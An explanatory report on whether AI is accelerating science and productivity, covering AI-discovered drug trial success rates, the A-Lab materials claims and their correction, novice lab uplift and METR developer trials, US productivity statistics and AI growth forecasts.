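AI can also choose a drug's target and design the drug. Insilico Medicine used it for both in developing rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the two steps took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. Another review, *Redefining drug discovery*, reports that 71 patients in China tolerated the drug well in a mid-stage trial and that its benefit increased with the dose. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), so Insilico may have saved about a fifth of the time.

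The most widely cited success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which covers companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind those rates. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group of people, 21 of the 24 drugs with results succeeded. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 did.

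Jayatunga and colleagues put the industry's usual success rate in phase 1 at 40 to 65 per cent. But the American drug regulator, the FDA, says about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. With only 24 AI drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97 per cent, so AI's lead over the FDA's figure could be luck. The phase 2 result is even less certain. The research firm PitchBook treats AI's 40 per cent as an improvement on an industry average of 29, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But ten drugs are far too few to tell, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

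If the pattern is real, a plausible explanation is that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules but no better than people at knowing what causes a disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, while phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients. Other explanations are less flattering to AI. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves.

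Even a real lead in phase 1 would have a limited benefit. If phase 1 success rises from 52 to 88 per cent and phase 2 success stays at 40, then 35 of every 100 drugs that enter trials will get through phase 2 instead of 21. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group, assuming no change in phase 3, considers the net effect positive but modest. Companies would also have to pay for more phase 2 trials, most of which would still fail.

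As of November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but it didn't get beyond an early trial, and Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*.

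### A robot laboratory for materials

Robots may help where the main limit is how many experiments people can run. In 2023, scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, described A-Lab, in which AI plans and interprets experiments and robots carry them out. They reported that it made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days (Chemistry World).

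Chemists at Princeton and University College London, including Palgrave (2024), examined A-Lab's results and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. Part of the problem was that A-Lab identified its products from the pattern of X-rays they scattered, and the pattern from a mixture of two known crystals can look like that of a single new one.

A-Lab's team published a correction in January 2026 after checking the X-ray patterns by hand (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). According to Briefly's summary, *Author correction*, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and could not decide about the other four. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new to science. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, gives the error rate as 12 per cent.

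A-Lab still made 36 intended compounds in 17 days, which is impressive and fits the view that AI acts like extra workers. But its verifier was too weak to support the project's larger claim. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* treats A-Lab as a test case for the gap between speed and reliability.

A 2024 paper by an MIT student about AI and materials scientists is not evidence for either picture, because MIT has disowned it.

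### Beginners at the laboratory bench

Most laboratories have no robots of this kind, but a chatbot might help people do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five biology tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and harder procedures. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

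Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without, though chance could explain that difference. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

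So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. It is better evidence against a very large effect on beginners.

Results for tasks done on a computer were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did even better, so beginners were not using them as effectively as they could have. At the bench, people also had to judge by eye whether cells were healthy and work without contaminating them. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

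The models in the trial were more than a year old by December 2026, and they often gave wrong answers on the task that involved DNA sequences. An expert would have caught more of these mistakes, and newer models may make fewer. The trial therefore doesn't measure how much current AI helps a trained biologist. It does show that models with high scores on written biology tests in 2025 did not turn beginners into competent experimenters within two months.

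### More papers, but more discoveries?

If AI were speeding up science in general, scientists might be publishing more. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, including older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

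But the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how far the most distant paper in each random batch lay from the batch's centre. This distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other than those that cited the same non-AI paper, so AI papers were followed by less discussion among the researchers who cited them.

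Ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI, which could explain the difference in output. The difference remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish the cause. Most of their data also predate chatbots, so the study offers little evidence about AI that can carry out research itself.

AlphaFold seems to have widened the range of topics instead, by drawing biologists towards neglected proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also present it as evidence against the worry about narrowing. Both findings can be true if scientists use AI mainly where data are plentiful, as Hao and colleagues found. Most AI tools would then draw people to well-studied subjects, while AlphaFold supplied data on subjects that had none.

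In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026), the economist James Brand looked for more recent signs of a speed-up on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Brand found that the number of papers on AI itself had more than quadrupled in recent years, while other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all. Authors who had posted papers before 2020 were putting their names on more papers, but their teams had also grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was roughly flat.

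Brand also found that mathematical papers did not contain more theorems than before. An AI reviewer examined 4,800 proofs and, if anything, found more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones, including simple algebra mistakes that a language model could have caught. Brand suspects that many researchers had not yet started using AI to check their work. Other possible reasons are that good models cost too much to run at scale, and that people can absorb only so many new results. All this came before the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics.

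Paper counts are a poor measure of discovery. Laboratories that built on AlphaFold found far more structures but published only about 5 per cent more papers. A scientist can also use AI to write up the same findings faster, or to split them into several papers, without discovering anything more. Journals and readers then have more to read. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, borrows a comparison for this: adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. Every paper also counts the same, so OpenAI's 6 October release would add 372 to the total, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add one.

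## What do workplace experiments and productivity statistics show?

Most people who use AI at work use it for tasks such as answering customers, writing reports and fixing software, rather than for discovery. Researchers have run many trials to measure how much it helps them, and forecasts such as Acemoglu's base their cost savings on trials like these. But the trials test help with work that people already do, so they can't settle whether AI will transform discovery. The jump that has already happened in mathematics is compatible with small gains in offices, and even large office gains might mean only that people finish the same tasks sooner.

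### Who gains from AI at work

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents. They received an AI assistant at different times, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average.

The weaker agents gained most, probably because the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents. In their 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the improvement for new and less skilled agents at 34 per cent. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which reviews earlier trials, notes that during outages of the assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it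 arrived.

These results are consistent with AI that spreads existing knowledge, which can raise output only so far. Suppose half of a team resolves two issues an hour and the other half resolves three. An assistant that brings everyone up to three raises the team's output by 20 per cent. To raise it further, the assistant would have to find a way of helping customers that none of the agents knew.

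Sharing doesn't always improve the result that matters, either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which AI improved agents' conversations with customers but not how well agents resolved the underlying problems.

Another weakness of trials inside one company is that the workers tend to have similar education, because the company has already chosen whom to hire. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this by recruiting 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 for an online experiment. Participants were randomly assigned to solve a business problem with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained much more. Differences in education still mattered when all of them did a second exercise without AI, which suggests that the assistant had narrowed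 the gap in output more than in unaided ability.

But weaker workers don't always gain the most. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model helped on average, but neither grades nor earlier knowledge predicted who would benefit. Skill in getting good answers out of the model and checking them did, and people without that skill gained little or even did worse. AI can also mislead capable people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a trial in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer.

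### Programmers who were slower than they thought

Early trials of AI with programmers had very good results. In one, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 55.8 per cent faster than those without it. But the task was to write a very basic web server, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs. Other studies counted the lines of code written or the tasks completed at companies. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code and people may split one job into several.

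*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that avoided both problems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and had strict standards. Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

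The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the result were further off, expecting savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many were specific to these developers and projects, and the researchers warn against applying the result to other work or to later models. The slowdown also makes sense if AI mostly shared existing knowledge in early 2025, because these developers already knew their projects far better than any model did. The developers badly misjudged their own speed, which is the trial's most worrying result for studies that rely on opinion. Anthropic's staff gave such an opinion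 in March 2026, when they estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Time per task when they could use AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
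| Original developers in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR does not trust the new figures because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from joining. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

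Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five, an average saving of 45 per cent. If the developer submits only the first five to the trial, it will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

Measuring time had become harder too. A developer who runs three AI agents on three tasks at once and finishes them all in three hours may report three hours for each task, although each took only one hour of the developer's time. Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

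METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, and by more than the raw figures suggest, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much. *METR's Progress Report* (2026) calls the effect of recent models "material acceleration". The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. AI therefore helped more on the kind of tasks that developers held back, which supports METR's suspicion that the raw figures understate the speed-up.

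Better trials of current systems would be valuable, because most of the published evidence is old by the standards of AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of programmers' productivity, with 3,535 participants in total, all of which appeared between 2022 and 2025. Few of those programmers could have handed a whole day's work to an agent. Estimates for 2026 rely on weaker methods, such as Kwa's calculation from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce.

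### The American productivity figures

If AI were making workers much more productive across the economy, output per hour should be rising faster, and it appears to be. *Bureau of Labor Statistics' Productivity and Costs* (2026), the official American release of 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the highest since 2020.

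Quarterly figures are very noisy, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth in the same quarter at 3.6 per cent. Growth was only 0.3 per cent in the first quarter, according to Quartz (2026), and in August the bureau put second-quarter growth at 1.4 per cent. Output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter.

Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019. That is well above the 1.5 per cent of 2007–2019 but almost the same as the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Part of the improvement came before many people used language models at work.

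Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide to technology because it leaves out growth from more equipment or a more skilled workforce. The latest annual figures, in the *Bureau of Labor Statistics' Total Factor Productivity* (2026), split growth in output per hour into three parts.

| Contribution to growth in output per hour | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for each hour worked | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
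| A more skilled and experienced workforce | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| TFP | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Total, which differs slightly because of rounding | 3.0% | 2.2% |

TFP growth nearly halved in 2025, while AI was spreading quickly. The 2025 figure is preliminary, and there is no annual figure for 2026 yet.

Investment explains part of the gap between output per hour and TFP. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, notes that spending on software grew by 11.1 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than spending on any other kind of asset. It thinks this investment may be starting to raise output per hour, but the slowdown in TFP suggests that businesses were not also becoming much more efficient. Building a data centre similarly adds to output during construction, and its computers later add to the capital behind each hour of work, so output per hour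 can rise even if TFP does not.

The bureau's detailed figures for capital stop at 2024, so it can't yet say how much data centres contributed in 2025. In 2024, computers and other information equipment accounted for 0.3 points of the 2.7 per cent growth in capital. Capital has a weight of about 0.4 in output, so this added about 0.1 points to economic growth. Software, research and other intellectual property added about 0.6 points. Spending on data centres has grown greatly since then.

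The business cycle can also change productivity without any new technology. Companies rarely change their staff as quickly as their sales change. In the third quarter of 2026, their output grew at a rate of 4.9 per cent while total hours stayed the same. This could be because they worked their existing staff harder, in which case productivity growth will slow once they hire, or because AI let the same staff do more, in which case it won't. One quarter of data can't show which explanation is right. Productivity also jumped in 2020, when the pandemic pushed less skilled people out of work and so raised the average skill of those who remained.

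Even if the trials are right, AI's effect on productivity across the economy should still be small. Korinek and colleagues assume that by mid-2026 AI could do or help with 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that people used it about one time in ten for those tasks, or for about 1.4 per cent of all work. Drawing partly on field trials, they assume that AI raised productivity by 35 to 57 per cent when it was used. Their formula gives a total rise in TFP of 0.25 to 0.38 per cent since 2024. TFP growth changed by more than that between 2024 and 2025 alone.

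An analysis of conversations with Claude gives a much larger estimate, implying that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they use it for. By the same formula, that would have raised TFP by about 1.3 per cent, which should be noticeable over two years. So national statistics can already provide evidence against the highest estimates, but they can't show whether AI is useful at all.

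Pay has lagged behind productivity. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reports that hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent after inflation over the year to the third quarter, and that workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. This fall is weak evidence about AI. Automation would lower the share by moving income from workers to the owners of machines, but the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT.

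### What GDP leaves out

AI may be doing more good than these figures show, because GDP mostly counts things that people pay for. If someone asks a free chatbot to check a lease instead of paying a lawyer $300, they are better off, but GDP is $300 lower. Korinek and colleagues leave such help at home out of their model because it is largely outside GDP. If 100 million Americans each got free help worth $100 a month, that would be worth $120 billion a year, or about 0.4 per cent of GDP. This is about as large as AI's total estimated effect on TFP so far.

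Improvements in quality are also easy to miss. If a software company uses AI to remove bugs but charges the same price, its measured output grows only if statisticians notice the improvement and adjust for it. The official productivity figures also exclude government and non-profit organisations, which include many hospitals and most universities.

Discoveries are especially hard to see in these accounts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the stock of research by adding up what businesses have spent on it, minus depreciation. If AI solves a problem for $1,000 that would have cost $1 million in researchers' work, the accounts record $1,000 of research. They record a larger benefit only when some business uses the result to produce more, which may take decades or never happen. AI could therefore solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics, as it did this autumn, with almost no effect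 on measured productivity.

None of this proves that true growth is much faster than measured growth. People already got uncounted benefits from free maps and search engines before language models existed, so the gap widens only if such benefits are growing faster than they used to. Statistics can also overstate growth, since money that companies spend on disappointing AI software still counts as investment.

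### Two forecasts and their assumptions

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI would affect economic growth. In its "rapid" scenario, as Cunningham describes it, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, while robots can find their way around any home. The experts thought annual growth between 2025 and 2050 would be about 1.5 percentage points higher in this scenario than in one where AI progresses slowly. If growth in the slow scenario were 2 per cent a year, the economy in 2050 would be about 44 per cent larger with rapid progress.

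Cunningham thinks this is far too low for AI that can do nearly everything. A few people told him they gave moderate forecasts because such AI might either raise or lower GDP. He replies that this uncertainty should have made their range of forecasts much wider. Instead, even their pessimistic forecasts were higher for the rapid scenario than for the future in general, so they seem to expect rapid progress to help growth in bad cases as well as good ones.

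Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 give a much wider range, from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to more than 13 points. All three start from mid-2026, when AI was involved in about 1.4 per cent of the economy's work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
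| AI's direct productivity gain, compared with mid-2026 | 3 times | 11 times | 38 times |
| Extra capital because of AI | 2% | 14% | 56% |
| Economic growth, compared with 2% without AI | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Most of the range comes from three inputs. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 2.5 times as many tasks as in the modest one, people use it three times as often for those tasks, and each use brings nearly three times the gain. Multiplied together, these make a twentyfold difference. Firms that automate also need more computers, and in the extreme scenario this extra capital adds more to GDP than the rise in TFP does. Even in the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 per cent it reached in the best year of the dot-com boom.

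The two forecasts are easier to reconcile than they look because their growth figures cover different periods. The extreme scenario's 15.4 per cent is for a single year in which AI is spreading very fast, while the 1.5 points in the institute's rapid scenario is an average over 25 years. The extreme scenario has far higher growth even though its AI is weaker, doing only about half of cognitive work, and its robots do not improve quickly. Spread over 25 years, the 32 per cent that AI adds to GDP by 2030 in that scenario would be only about 1.1 points of extra growth a year. The forecasts disagree about timing and about how much AI would add after 2030. The experts' figure makes sense only if businesses are slow to adopt very capable AI, or if tasks that still need people hold back everything else.

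Hardly any of the growth in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes from discovery, because they assume that AI adds only as much to research as it adds to GDP. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 per cent because AI does existing work more cheaply. If that happened, it would strongly support the view that AI acts like extra workers, but it would be almost no evidence about whether AI can transform discovery as AlphaZero transformed games.

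Nearly all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 fit all of them. The scenarios should differ visibly in the share of work done with AI before they do in GDP. Korinek and colleagues' curves show that share reaching about 2 per cent by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario and about 7 per cent in the extreme one.
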